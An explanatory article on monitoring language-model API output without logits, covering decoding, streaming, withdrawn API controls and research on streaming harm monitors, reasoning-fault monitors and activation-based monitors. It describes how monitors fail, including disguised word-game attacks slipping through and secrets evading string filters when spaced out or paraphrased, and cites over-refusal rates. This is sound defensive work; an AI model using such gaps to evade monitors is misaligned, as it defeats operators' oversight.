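# Monitoring and correcting language-model API output without access to logits or decoding

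## What can an application see and control when it calls a model through an API?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run models on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text over the internet to the provider's servers, which send text back. Many customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and document summarisers work this way. The developer or organisation that builds an application on the model is the operator, and the operator's own code around the API call is the wrapper.

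Models make mistakes that an operator would like to catch before a user reads them or other software acts on them. An answer may contain harmful content, break the format a program expects, repeat one sentence until it reaches the length limit, or build on an error from earlier in the conversation. The provider can address these faults during decoding, when the model's output is chosen piece by piece, but an application calling the model through an API has no access to that process. The application can read the output it receives, stop the answer, change its next request, and ask again. How much these measures can correct depends on where they intervene.

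### From a conversation to an answer, one token at a time

Models read and write text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Google estimates that a token is about four characters long, but the length depends on the tokenizer, the fixed scheme that splits text into tokens. Anthropic reports that the tokenizer it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens from the same text than its older ones.

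A conversation reaches the model as one long row of tokens. The provider's servers take the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the model's earlier answers, mark where each begins, and join them end to end. Then a loop starts:

1. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the whole row so far.
2. The provider's software converts the logits into probabilities and picks one token.
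3. It appends that token to the row.
4. It returns to the first step with a row that is one token longer. The loop ends when the model produces a special end marker, when the answer reaches a length limit, or when the text matches a stop sequence, a string that the operator named in advance.

Decoding is the part of this that turns logits into a chosen token, over and over, until the answer ends. The usual conversion from logits to probabilities is the softmax function. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

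*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is a setting called temperature. Suppose the row ends with "The capital of Australia is" and, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary has only three tokens. At *T* = 1 the exponentials of the logits 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives the middle column of probabilities below.

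| Token | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Sydney | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software picks the token with the highest logit. Two other common settings drop unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With top-p at 0.9 and *T* = 1, Canberra and Sydney together reach 91%, so top-p drops Melbourne and rescales the other two probabilities to 73.1% and 26.9%.

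At *T* = 1, the software draws Sydney about one time in four, and every later logit then depends on a row containing the false statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The basic loop never deletes a token. The model may correct the statement later or continue as if it were true.

A wrapper that receives only text gets "Sydney", with no indication that "Canberra" was much more probable. Log probabilities, or logprobs, would show this. They are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, here −0.41 for Canberra and −1.41 for Sydney. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes one setting that returns logprobs for the chosen tokens and another that lists up to five top candidates at each step, with the caution that the chosen token may not be the top one.

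The provider can act at every point in the loop. For example, it can set Sydney's logit to minus infinity before drawing a token, which leaves Canberra at 88.1% and Melbourne at 11.9%. Structured outputs, which keep an answer in a format the operator specifies, typically rely on such interventions. Watermarking may too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), text from several Claude models now carries a watermark, but text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not if the request changes temperature, top-p or top-k. That would make sense if the watermark is added when the software picks the token.

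The wrapper chooses the input text before the generation loop starts and reads the output once the loop is running. Stop sequences and length limits also give the operator a little control inside the loop. The operator sets them beforehand, and the provider's software enforces them during generation.

Even the model's output is only partly visible to the wrapper. Many current models write reasoning, or working text, before the answer. The same loop produces both, but the wrapper usually receives only the answer. In a sample response that Microsoft prints for GPT-5, one of the OpenAI models it hosts, 1,792 of the 2,919 output tokens (61%) were hidden reasoning. According to the *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google's API returns "thought signatures", encrypted representations of the reasoning that the client passes back on the next call but cannot read.

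### Streaming, and who keeps the history

By default, OpenAI's servers finish the whole answer before sending any of it. With streaming switched on, they send it in pieces while the model is still generating. According to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, the first event marks the start of the response, "delta" events carry new text, and a final event reports completion or an error. By joining the deltas together, the wrapper always has the answer's prefix, the part produced so far. Streaming exists mainly to spare users the wait for long answers, but it also lets the wrapper intervene before the answer is finished. OpenAI warns that partial answers may be harder to evaluate than whole ones.

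The model retains nothing of an answer once it is complete. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, and the logits depend only on the tokens supplied. Each new question in a conversation must therefore be supplied to the model along with the earlier questions and answers. Most APIs have left this to the client, an arrangement engineers call stateless. It lets any server handle any request, and the provider does not have to store the conversation between calls. In Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the operator sends the full history with each request by default.

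In a 10,000-token conversation made up of twenty 500-token exchanges, the wrapper resends a total of 95,000 tokens of old text. Providers reduce the cost by caching the computation for any opening stretch of text that hasn't changed since the last call. In the price list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a million input tokens cost $10 at the full rate and $1 when cached.

An operator's wrapper can therefore edit the conversation history. Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that the operator can write them. If the wrapper replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra" in an old answer, the model works from the corrected text and has no separate memory of the original. However, some newer Claude models can reject a request that sends back a reasoning block if the wrapper has changed the text before it.

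Providers have begun offering to store the conversation history. Google launched its Interactions API on December 11, 2025 (Google, 2026), and now advises developers to use it for conversations by sending the identifier of the previous interaction. OpenAI has a similar identifier. Anthropic put "message threads" into beta on November 2, 2026. Its servers hold the conversation and the wrapper sends only what is new, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Storing the history with the provider reduces traffic but gives the wrapper somewhat less control. To remove something from the old text, the wrapper still needs its own copy to edit and send.

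A wrapper can therefore do three things about a bad answer. It can cancel the stream before the answer is complete (interruption), remove or replace earlier text before sending it to the model again (history pruning), and call the model again after stopping or rejecting an answer (re-invocation).

OpenAI has recently added "mid-turn steering", an option somewhere between interruption and re-invocation that its *Using GPT-6* lists among the new features. The wrapper sends a further user instruction while the model is still working, and the API keeps the completed work and includes the instruction in a continuation. This could avoid a good deal of repeated work when the model works for a long time. The wrapper can still only add words to the input, not choose tokens in the output.

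### What the major APIs exposed in late 2026

Operators could once commonly set the temperature. Some services also let them read logprobs, and some let them write the first words of the model's answer (prefill). The three providers have withdrawn much of this control from their newest models. Google deprecated its sampling settings (temperature, top-p and top-k) on July 21, 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7, it warned that code written for Haiku 4.5 could break, partly because the new model can reject both sampling settings and prefill. The limits vary by model, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists them for one model. For comparison, the last column covers a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make it up and run it.

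| | OpenAI: GPT-6 family | Anthropic: newest Claude models | Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash and later | Open-weight model on the operator's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logprobs** | OpenAI allows them only with reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot turn it off | No such field in the sample responses from Anthropic | Google Cloud describes them in a general guide older than Gemini 4 | Yes, and the full logits |
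| **Sampling settings** | Same condition as logprobs | On Fable 5.1, AWS lists temperature 1.0 or unset, top-p 0.99 or unset, no top-k | Google ignores them, with errors to follow in later generations | Any value |
| **Stop sequences** | Not covered in the GPT-6 guide | Yes, with a field in the response for the matching sequence | Not among the settings Google has withdrawn | Yes |
| **Prefill** | GPT-6 Astra does not support the legacy completions endpoint, which continued raw text | Error on every model after Claude 4.5 | Error | Yes |
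| **Reasoning text** | Hidden; Microsoft offers summaries but does not guarantee them | Empty by default, summary on request | Google returns encrypted signatures | Full text |
| **History** | Client or server | Client by default, server in beta | Client or server, with server recommended | Operator's choice |

Google cites quality as its reason for withdrawing sampling settings. Adjusting the temperature often helped earlier models, but Google tuned Gemini 3's reasoning for the default of 1.0 and cautions that a lower value may cause looping or worse results on hard mathematics. Lowering the temperature to get more dependable answers could therefore make them less dependable. Frequency and presence penalties, which discourage repetition by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared, are also unavailable on Gemini 3.6 Flash. A request that sets them produces an error, according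 to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Google has also dropped the setting for requesting several candidate answers at once, so a wrapper that compares alternatives must make several calls.

The main control operators have now is an effort setting. OpenAI offers levels from "low" to "max" on GPT-6 Astra. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list four thinking levels for Gemini 4 Neon, with "high" as the default. A higher level generally makes the model reason more before it answers, which takes more time and tokens. The setting doesn't let the operator control how the software picks a token from the scores.

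With prefill, the operator supplied the opening words of the answer, the servers placed them at the start of the model's turn, and the model continued from there. This was the closest a wrapper came to writing inside the answer. Anthropic's example uses a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant". The operator supplies "The answer is (" and limits the output to one token, and Claude Opus 4.5 returns the letter C.

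Claude Opus 5.5 does not accept a prefill, so Anthropic's replacement uses the system prompt to ask for the letter alone. It also raises the length limit to 1,024 tokens, since the model's reasoning counts toward the limit. The wrapper then finds the text in the response, trims it and checks that it is A, B or C. This produces the same letter but takes 32 output tokens instead of one. As Anthropic points out, an instruction, unlike a prefill, does not guarantee how the response starts, so the wrapper has to check the answer after the model generates it. If the check fails, the wrapper should look at why the response ended. It can raise the limit and resend if the model ran out of tokens, try another model after a refusal, and otherwise resend the request or report the failure.

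Losing prefill also limits a wrapper that interrupts answers. With prefill, the wrapper could cut an answer at the first bad sentence, send back the good part, and have the model continue from exactly that point. Without it, the wrapper can still quote the good part in a new message and ask for a continuation, but the model then begins a new turn and may reword the earlier part or start over. Operators who depend on prefill have fewer models left to use. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and deprecated Opus 4.5, and the replacements it recommends for both reject a prefill.

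Anthropic has also removed two related controls. According to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request returns an error if it turns reasoning off or forces the model to use a tool (a function in other software that the model can ask to run). The operator can ask for a tool call in the prompt and specify the form it must take, but can no longer require one.

Hidden reasoning probably limits a monitor more than any of these, because it restricts what the wrapper can see. If a model settles on a wrong plan or starts repeating itself in its reasoning, the wrapper will see only a long delay, a high token count or a wrong final answer. Summaries of the reasoning recover some of this, but they may leave out the step where it went wrong.

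The hidden part can include text that applications used to show their users. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that the short notes the model writes between tool calls now arrive in the same kind of block as its reasoning, with the text empty by default. An application that displayed those notes as progress updates stops showing them, and no error appears. The operator can restore the text by changing a display setting. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is less promising, since Anthropic may decline such requests, and Microsoft warns that extracting raw reasoning by unsupported means may breach its policies and lead to restriction or suspension. Providers withhold this kind of access partly to make their models harder to copy.

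Along with the text, each Claude response includes a stop reason and a count of tokens used. The stop reason shows whether the response ended normally, hit its length limit, or was declined by the provider's safety classifiers. The application needs to check it explicitly, because Opus 5.5 returns a refusal with an HTTP success code. A wrapper that checks only for error codes would treat the refusal as an answer.

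An operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it faces none of these restrictions and can read every logit and alter the decoding loop between any two tokens. One company can offer both open-weight and API-only models. Google released the weights of Gemma 4 in April 2026, and the hosting company EmpirioLabs accepts temperatures from 0 to 2 for it, while Google's own API ignores that setting on Gemini 3.6 Flash. But EmpirioLabs also serves its models through an API, so its customers get only the settings it chooses to pass on. Even a generous set of these may not include the logits. Full control requires running the model oneself, on hardware that the operator must buy or rent and maintain, and this is not possible for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini models in the table.

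## What can a monitor detect from unfinished text, and what does it miss?

A wrapper that reads a stream has only the text received so far. The monitor is the part of the wrapper that judges this text. It may be a set of rules or a second language model, usually much smaller than the one it monitors. If the monitor waited for the complete answer, a streaming application would already have shown that answer to the user. Most research on early monitoring concerns harmful content.

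### Why a prefix is harder to judge than a complete answer

A monitor can be certain of some faults as soon as they appear. If an answer must never contain a certain password, for example, it has failed once the password appears. A monitor can't be certain that a warning or a closing bracket is missing until the answer ends. Harmful content mostly lies between these two cases. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how to overdose", which a monitor may block at the word "overdose" even if the answer is about preventing overdoses. A monitor may also make the opposite mistake and pass an answer that opens with a moral warning but then gives the harmful instructions anyway.

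In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers on complete answers and then ran them on every prefix. For the largest classifier, which used Qwen2.5-7B, checking every prefix instead of only the whole answer lowered the miss rate from 7.7% to 1.6%, because more checks give more chances to catch harmful text. It also raised the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged from 6.7% to 36.8%, so more than a third of them would have been cut off.

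Training labels are part of the cause. Most safety datasets mark a whole answer as harmful or harmless and don't say where the harm begins. If developers copy the "harmful" label onto every token of a harmful answer, the classifier learns to flag ordinary openings. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their own monitor with copied labels and with labels that rose toward the point where the harm seemed to start. On one test set, the copied labels led to 137 false alarms and 10 misses, compared with 38 false alarms and 31 misses for the rising labels.

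### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden strings, a pattern that matches card numbers, or a parser for the format a program expects. It needs no training data and always gives the same result on the same text.

When output is streamed, a forbidden code such as "HERON-42" may arrive as "HER" in one piece and "ON-42" in the next, and searching each piece alone would miss it. The monitor therefore has to track how much of a forbidden string the text has matched so far and hold back the piece that completes it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) shows that such a mechanism makes exactly the same release decisions as the buffered procedure the paper specifies. This guarantee covers only the declared policy. If the model puts spaces between the characters of the code or describes it in words, the text passes, because the mechanism cannot interpret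 paraphrase or context.

A format parser can reject a prefix at the first illegal character, such as a letter where the format requires a digit, but it can't detect a missing bracket until the stream ends. A monitor can also catch a loop in unfinished text by counting repeated phrases.

### Scoring every token

Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor to judge prefixes from the start. Training it required a label for each token, so they first made FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-answer pairs. Some answers came from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset, and others from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without safety restrictions. They labelled the newly generated answers by majority vote among three moderation tools (Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard). A language model then labelled each sentence. In harmful sentences, they marked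 the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the other tokens as harmless. This is crude, since a harmful sentence usually has some harmless nouns, but the two more sophisticated labelling methods they tried gave worse results.

The monitor itself is a separate language model. For each new token it computes a score from the user's prompt and the text so far. It counts the tokens whose score passes a threshold and raises the alarm when the count reaches a number *k*. During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and a penalty ties the two judgements together:

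penalty = −log(1 − *h* + *h* · *t*)

Here *h* is the probability that the whole answer is harmful and *t* is the highest score of any token. If *h* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If *t* rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. This pushes the monitor to find at least one harmful token in every harmful answer, and brings some knowledge of complete answers into the scores for single tokens. The second scorer is no longer needed after training.

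On the held-out 10% of FineHarm, the 7-billion-parameter version flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. It flagged answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and over 80% of its detections came within the first 30%. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increases precision (the share of alarms that are correct) from about 84% to 98%, but lowers recall (the share of harmful answers caught) from about 99% to 91%. The operator can adjust *k*, and would probably want it low for a children's service and higher for a customer-service bot.

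These very low error rates deserve a little suspicion. The test answers had the same sources and labelling process as the training answers, so the test mainly measures how well the monitor reproduces those labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the word-class rule misses some nuances of harm and that the monitor may fail on kinds of content absent from its training data. Still, the monitor seems to have learned more than a list of bad words. In one answer that began by calling poaching illegal, it responded to the "However" just before a step-by-step guide.

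### Checking at the end of each sentence

A single token often tells a monitor little, and checking every token requires hundreds of checks per answer. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks once per sentence instead. The wrapper collects tokens until it reaches punctuation that ends a sentence, then sends the monitor the user's question and everything written so far. It releases the sentence if the monitor approves. A check takes about 36 milliseconds and can run while the model writes the next sentence, so at ordinary speeds the user barely notices it.

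To train SentGuard, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 full and partial conversations that they assembled. They trained it first on full conversations, then on both full and partial ones. Some of the conversations came from simulated harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer written by language models, and others came from Aegis 2.0, a public dataset. Each conversation is labeled safe, uncertain or unsafe. The unsafe ones include many prefixes that stop near the first unsafe sentence, where the decision is hardest.

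Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point before they ended, with rates ranging from about 4.5% on the WildGuard test set to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. On BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers about harmful subjects, it had still not flagged 6.8% of the unsafe answers after six sentences. Without training on prefixes, its detection rate within two sentences on WildGuard fell from 88.7% to 61.3%.

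Yu and colleagues also ran several monitors made for complete answers on the same growing prefixes, and the results should worry anyone who plans to use one without adapting it. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a moderation model from Alibaba's Qwen team, had an F1 score of 95.3 out of 100 on complete StreamSafe answers, where F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). But when run on prefixes, it flagged 45.4% of the safe answers at least once.

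Capable general-purpose models gave uneven results as monitors. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 29.3% of the safe answers in Safe-RLHF, and Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised only 18.4% of WildGuard's unsafe answers from their first sentence. Newer models may well do better, but they would still have to judge each answer without seeing the rest of it.

How early an alarm comes depends on the test as much as on the monitor. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a sentence-level monitor called ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, half of them within the first 7% of the text. The alarms came this early because the answers were recognizably harmful within their first sentence or two, and because the threshold favoured early alarms over a low false-alarm rate. The result would not carry over to answers that only turn harmful on the third page.

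### Forecasting where the answer is going

These monitors mostly look for harm already in the text. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a monitor called StreamGuard to estimate the harm in the text still to come. Their example is the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but is likely to be followed by them.

The training target for a prefix is the average harm of several possible endings:

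*v* = (1/*M*) Σ *O*(prefix + ending *m*)

*O* is a score between 0 and 1 from a moderation model that reads the complete text, and *M* is the number of endings. In the main setup, four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families wrote four endings each. If the moderation model gave 12 of the 16 endings a score of 1 and the rest 0, the target would be 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this target from the prefix alone, so it doesn't generate any endings when it monitors a real answer. Its prompts came from the training portions of four public datasets, including WildGuard and BeaverTails.

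Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which learns to find the first point at which the text is already unsafe. They tested both on 813 unsafe answers, each labeled with the sentence where the harm starts. The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the answers by the end of that sentence, flagged 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% by the end of the sentence, flagged 2.2% later, and missed 7.9%, which is about 24 more answers than StreamGuard missed. On a separate set of harmless answers with alarming vocabulary, each monitor flagged about 4.5%.

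Forecasting seems to help somewhat, but the harmful sentence comes first in 91% of the 813 answers, so this test is a limited measure of how much forecasting can help.

How the endings are combined affects the balance between misses and false alarms. Using the worst ending as the target, instead of the average, lowers misses to 3.8% and raises false alarms to 6.8%. Using the mildest ending raises misses to 8.6% and lowers false alarms to 4.1%.

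StreamGuard learned how certain Llama and Qwen models would continue a text, but the API model an operator is monitoring may continue it differently, perhaps by switching to a refusal. Timely alarms dropped to 85.9% when the endings came from Qwen2.5-7B alone, so the choice of models matters. Any mistakes the judging model makes also carry over into the targets.

FreoStream checks a monitor's warnings by forecasting the rest of the answer. A small token-level monitor reads the stream, and the forecast runs only after it flags a token. A second copy of the same model, with extra training, then writes a short summary of how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the answer as a whole, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". GPT-4o wrote the summaries for the training examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped filter out those that didn't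 match the real continuation.

With GPT-4o as the monitored model, Wang, Shen and colleagues report that FreoStream had an over-refusal rate of 7.2% on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, against 28.4% for the basic monitor. Without the second opinion, FreoStream's rate was 28.7%, so the second opinion accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The attack success rate rose slightly as a result, from 12.0% to 12.5%. The attacks that still succeeded were often well disguised. For example, attacks that hide the request in a word game succeeded 27.4% of the time.

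### Checking the reasoning

An answer can be harmless and still wrong. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built the Reasoning Safety Monitor to catch mistakes in a model's working text before they reach the answer. The monitor looks for six faults: misreading the problem, using invalid logic, miscalculating, looping, drifting off the subject, and jumping to a conclusion without any steps.

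The design requires no training. The software splits the reasoning at blank lines, or after 512 tokens if there are none. For each new step, it sends an ordinary language model the problem, all the steps so far and a description of the six faults. That model returns a verdict, a confidence level, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. It is instructed not to flag speculation such as "Maybe X is true", because good reasoning contains a lot of it. The monitor stops the reasoning model at the first fault.

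The test set had 600 faulty chains of reasoning, 100 from each of six sources. With Gemini 3 Flash as the verifier, the monitor found the first faulty step in 92% of them. The best alternative, a model trained to score steps in mathematics, found it in 74%. The monitor raised false alarms on 2.1% of correct chains from one benchmark and 5.8% from another.

The monitor was weakest on invalid logic, at 77%. Invalid logic and wrong calculation were the most common faults in the chains with ordinary mistakes. Four of the six sources were deliberate attacks on the model, which often leave a more obvious trace, so an operator mainly worried about ordinary mistakes can probably expect less than 92%.

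The monitor needs the raw reasoning as the model writes it. Wang and colleagues say that services which return only a summary or the final answer fall outside its scope. This now excludes most of the leading models available through an API. An operator who runs an open-weight model can use the whole design, but everyone else can check only the working shown in the answer. If the wrapper asks for a worked solution, the monitor can still find a wrong sum in it, but that solution is written for the reader and may differ from the reasoning that produced the result.

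Jumping to a conclusion, one of the six faults, also stops making sense when the model's reasoning is hidden. An answer with no visible steps would count as a jump, even though the model may have reasoned for a thousand tokens before giving it.

### How false alarms accumulate

A monitor that checks an answer many times has many chances to be wrong about it. Suppose it flags a harmless prefix with probability *a* at each check. It passes one check with probability 1 − *a*, and if the checks are independent it passes *m* of them with probability (1 − *a*)^*m*. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

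1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*

If a monitor makes one error in a thousand checks (*a* = 0.001) and runs 200 checks (*m* = 200), the chance of at least one error is about 18%, assuming errors are independent. With 16 checks, one per sentence of a short answer, the chance is 1.6%. To keep it at 1% over 200 checks, the monitor's error rate would have to be about one in 20,000.

The checks are correlated, though, because the prefix at token 101 is the prefix at token 100 with one token added. A monitor that passes one will usually pass the other. If all 200 checks always gave the same result, the total would stay at 0.1%, the rate for a single check. If no answer received more than one false alarm, the total would be 200 × 0.001 = 20%. Assuming independence gives a figure close to this upper limit, and the real figure should be lower, often much lower.

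More realistically, the errors cluster on certain subjects. Suppose 1% of harmless answers deal with something like overdose prevention, and the monitor flags these with probability 0.1 at each check and never flags the others. The average per check is still 0.001. Over 200 checks, almost every answer on the sensitive subject triggers an alarm and no other answer does, so the total is 1%. That is far better than 18% for the service as a whole, but much worse for people who ask about overdose prevention, and asking again won't help them much.

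Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it checked them complete. Harmless answers in FineHarm average a little over 200 words, so independent checks at that error rate throughout each answer would have flagged nearly all of them. The classifier actually flagged 36.8%. The stopping rule, which could wait for as many as ten flagged tokens, explains part of the gap, but correlation between checks probably explains much of it.

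One common remedy is to require two flags in a row, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does. If the checks were independent, the chance of two consecutive false flags would be one in a million at any given point and about 0.02% over 200 checks. Neighbouring checks tend to err together, so the real gain is smaller. Waiting for the second flag also delays the alarm by at least one token. Another remedy is to send doubtful cases to a slower, more careful check. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, ResponseGuard handed off the half of its cases where it was least confident, and its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

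When a published false-alarm rate already covers a whole answer, as SentGuard's 7.41% does, the operator shouldn't compound it again. Even so, the rate can be too high. If 10 of every 10,000 answers are harmful, a monitor with SentGuard's average rates would catch nine of them within two sentences and flag about 740 of the harmless ones. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because test sets contain unusually many sensitive questions, but the operator has to measure how many fewer on its own traffic. Each false alarm means either losing an answer or making another call.

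### What does text-only access cost?

A provider, or an operator running an open-weight model, can monitor the model's activations as well as its text. Activations, also called hidden states, are lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token, and a small classifier can take them as input. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that this gives the defender an advantage. An attacker works through the prompt and sees the output, so a monitor limited to the same text has no information the attacker lacks.

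Reading a model's activations may give a monitor less of an advantage over reading the text than it seems to. The model computes its activations from the tokens it is given, so if the wrapper can see all of those tokens, the activations contain no further facts about the conversation. They do contain the larger model's processing of those facts, which a small text monitor may be unable to reproduce. Experiments are needed to measure how much that processing helps.

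The table compares Qwen3Guard-Stream, which reads text, with three monitors that work inside the model. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a random unsafe example a higher score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test set | Measure | Text monitor | Internal monitor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval (streaming version) | F1 | 92.8 | 93.6 | Wei and colleagues |
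| WildGuard (streaming version) | F1 | 80.8 | 85.9 | same |
| Aegis 2.0 | F1 | 86.3 | 86.8 | same |
| BeaverTails | F1 | 86.7 | 87.4 | same |
| WildGuard (original) | F1 | 78.3 | 73.9 | same |
| DiaSafety | AUROC | 0.683 | 0.714 | *AERIC* (2026) |
| Harmful Advice | AUROC | 0.822 | 0.858 | same |
| 813 unsafe answers | Caught at a 5% false-alarm budget | 84.7% | 83.6% | *Run One, Get Two* (2026) |

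The first five rows concern ADTGuard, which selects four of the model's layers at each token and tracks how the signs of harm develop. The text monitor had extra training on the same data, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Averaged over the five sets, ADTGuard scores 85.5 and the text monitor 85.0. ADTGuard's largest lead is on one of the two sets where it checked every token and the text monitor checked only every tenth. When both judged complete answers, the best text monitor in the study beat ADTGuard on four of the five sets.

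AERIC is designed to detect subtler harm, such as bad medical advice in a friendly tone. It combines three scores, with only 387 trainable parameters in total: one for harm likely to start soon, one for signs of appropriate support (which counts against an alarm), and one for drift away from a safe reply to the same prompt. AERIC ranked the examples better than the text monitor on both sets, by three to four points, but the 95% intervals overlap, and even AERIC is well short of reliable on DiaSafety.

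*AERIC* also reports a much larger advantage in early alarms. On one set of harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, AERIC fired within 64 tokens in 64% of cases, compared with 11% for the text monitor Qwen3Guard-Stream. The comparison is uneven because AERIC's threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe examples in a calibration set, while Qwen3Guard-Stream kept its standard setting. The answers also had no labels, so an alarm on a harmless refusal would count as a success.

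*Run One, Get Two* compares ToRA, a monitor for models that an operator runs locally, with a text monitor at the same false-alarm budget. At a 5% budget, ToRA caught slightly fewer unsafe answers than the text monitor, and at 1% the two were within 1.5 points of each other. But ToRA was faster at the 1% budget, with a median delay of about 8 tokens after the harm began, compared with 17 for the text monitor, perhaps partly because the text monitor waits for two flags in a row.

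Internal monitors also need less computation. AERIC, an internal monitor, added 2.3% to the time a model took to answer, while Qwen3Guard-Stream, which reads the text, added 79%. Both ran on the same graphics card as the model, but a wrapper that calls an outside API would run its text monitor on separate hardware. The operator would have to pay for that hardware, but most of the monitor's work could overlap with generation.

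On this evidence, a monitor that reads only text loses at most a few points of accuracy, and sometimes none, compared with one that reads activations, and it detects problems some tokens later. But in all of these accuracy tests, the text monitor could read everything the model had written. When reasoning is hidden, the activations depend on tokens that the wrapper never receives. An internal monitor could detect a bad plan as it forms, while a text monitor would have to wait for it to show in the answer. The text monitor's disadvantage could be much larger in that case, and these benchmarks don't measure it.

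### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

A monitor for harm will pass "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Token probabilities can help catch such factual errors because they indicate how sure the model was. In the earlier example, the model gave Canberra 66.5%, Sydney 24.5% and Melbourne 9.0%. Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, is one way to summarise this spread. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has an equal share. Here it is 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. A wrapper that received this number could mark the answer as doubtful or look the fact up.

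Next-token entropy measures how uncertain the model is, so it can miss false claims that the model makes confidently. It is also weak evidence of where a long answer is heading, because it covers only the next token. *AERIC* makes the same point about using next-token preferences to detect harm. Entropy can also rise when the model is confident of a fact but splits probability between two wordings of it.

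The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly return no probabilities, but a wrapper can estimate them by asking the same question several times. With the probabilities above, two calls would return different cities 49% of the time, and five calls would all return Canberra only 13% of the time, so disagreement is a useful warning. Measuring the probabilities precisely takes many more calls. Ten calls estimate Canberra's 66.5% with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and a hundred calls reduce that to about 5, while a log probability would give the exact figure in one call.

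Sampling has one advantage over raw probabilities: the wrapper can compare what the answers mean and count "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as the same. Its main weakness is the same as theirs, which is that it often misses errors the model makes with high confidence. If the model gave the wrong answer, Sydney, a probability of 95%, five calls would all return Sydney 77% of the time, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

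Wang and colleagues tested this approach in their comparison of reasoning monitors, using SelfCheck, an older method that has the model regenerate each reasoning step and compares the new version with the original. SelfCheck found the first faulty step in 33% of the chains, against 92% for the Reasoning Safety Monitor. It did best on loops, at 57%. On other faults, the regenerated step tended to contain the same error as the original. SelfCheck also flagged more than half of the correct chains and doubled the response time.

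The test put SelfCheck at a disadvantage because most of the chains came from attacks, and a second attempt from the same poisoned prompt is likely to go wrong in the same way. Still, the result suggests that comparing samples is better at detecting uncertainty than consistent mistakes. To catch consistent mistakes, the wrapper needs an independent source, such as a different model, a calculator or a database.

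### Moderation scores from the provider

An operator who doesn't want to run a monitor can use the provider's. OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, takes text and returns a score for each of several categories of harm. The wrapper compares the scores with its own thresholds and acts on the result.

This saves the operator a lot of work, but the difficulties with prefixes remain. Li and colleagues class the service among the monitors made for complete text. A wrapper that submits every new sentence is therefore likely to raise more false alarms than one that submits the finished answer, and they will accumulate in the same way. Each check also requires a network request. The scores may not be probabilities, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that 80% of such texts are harmful. The operator has to choose thresholds using examples from its own application and retest them when the provider changes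 the scoring model.

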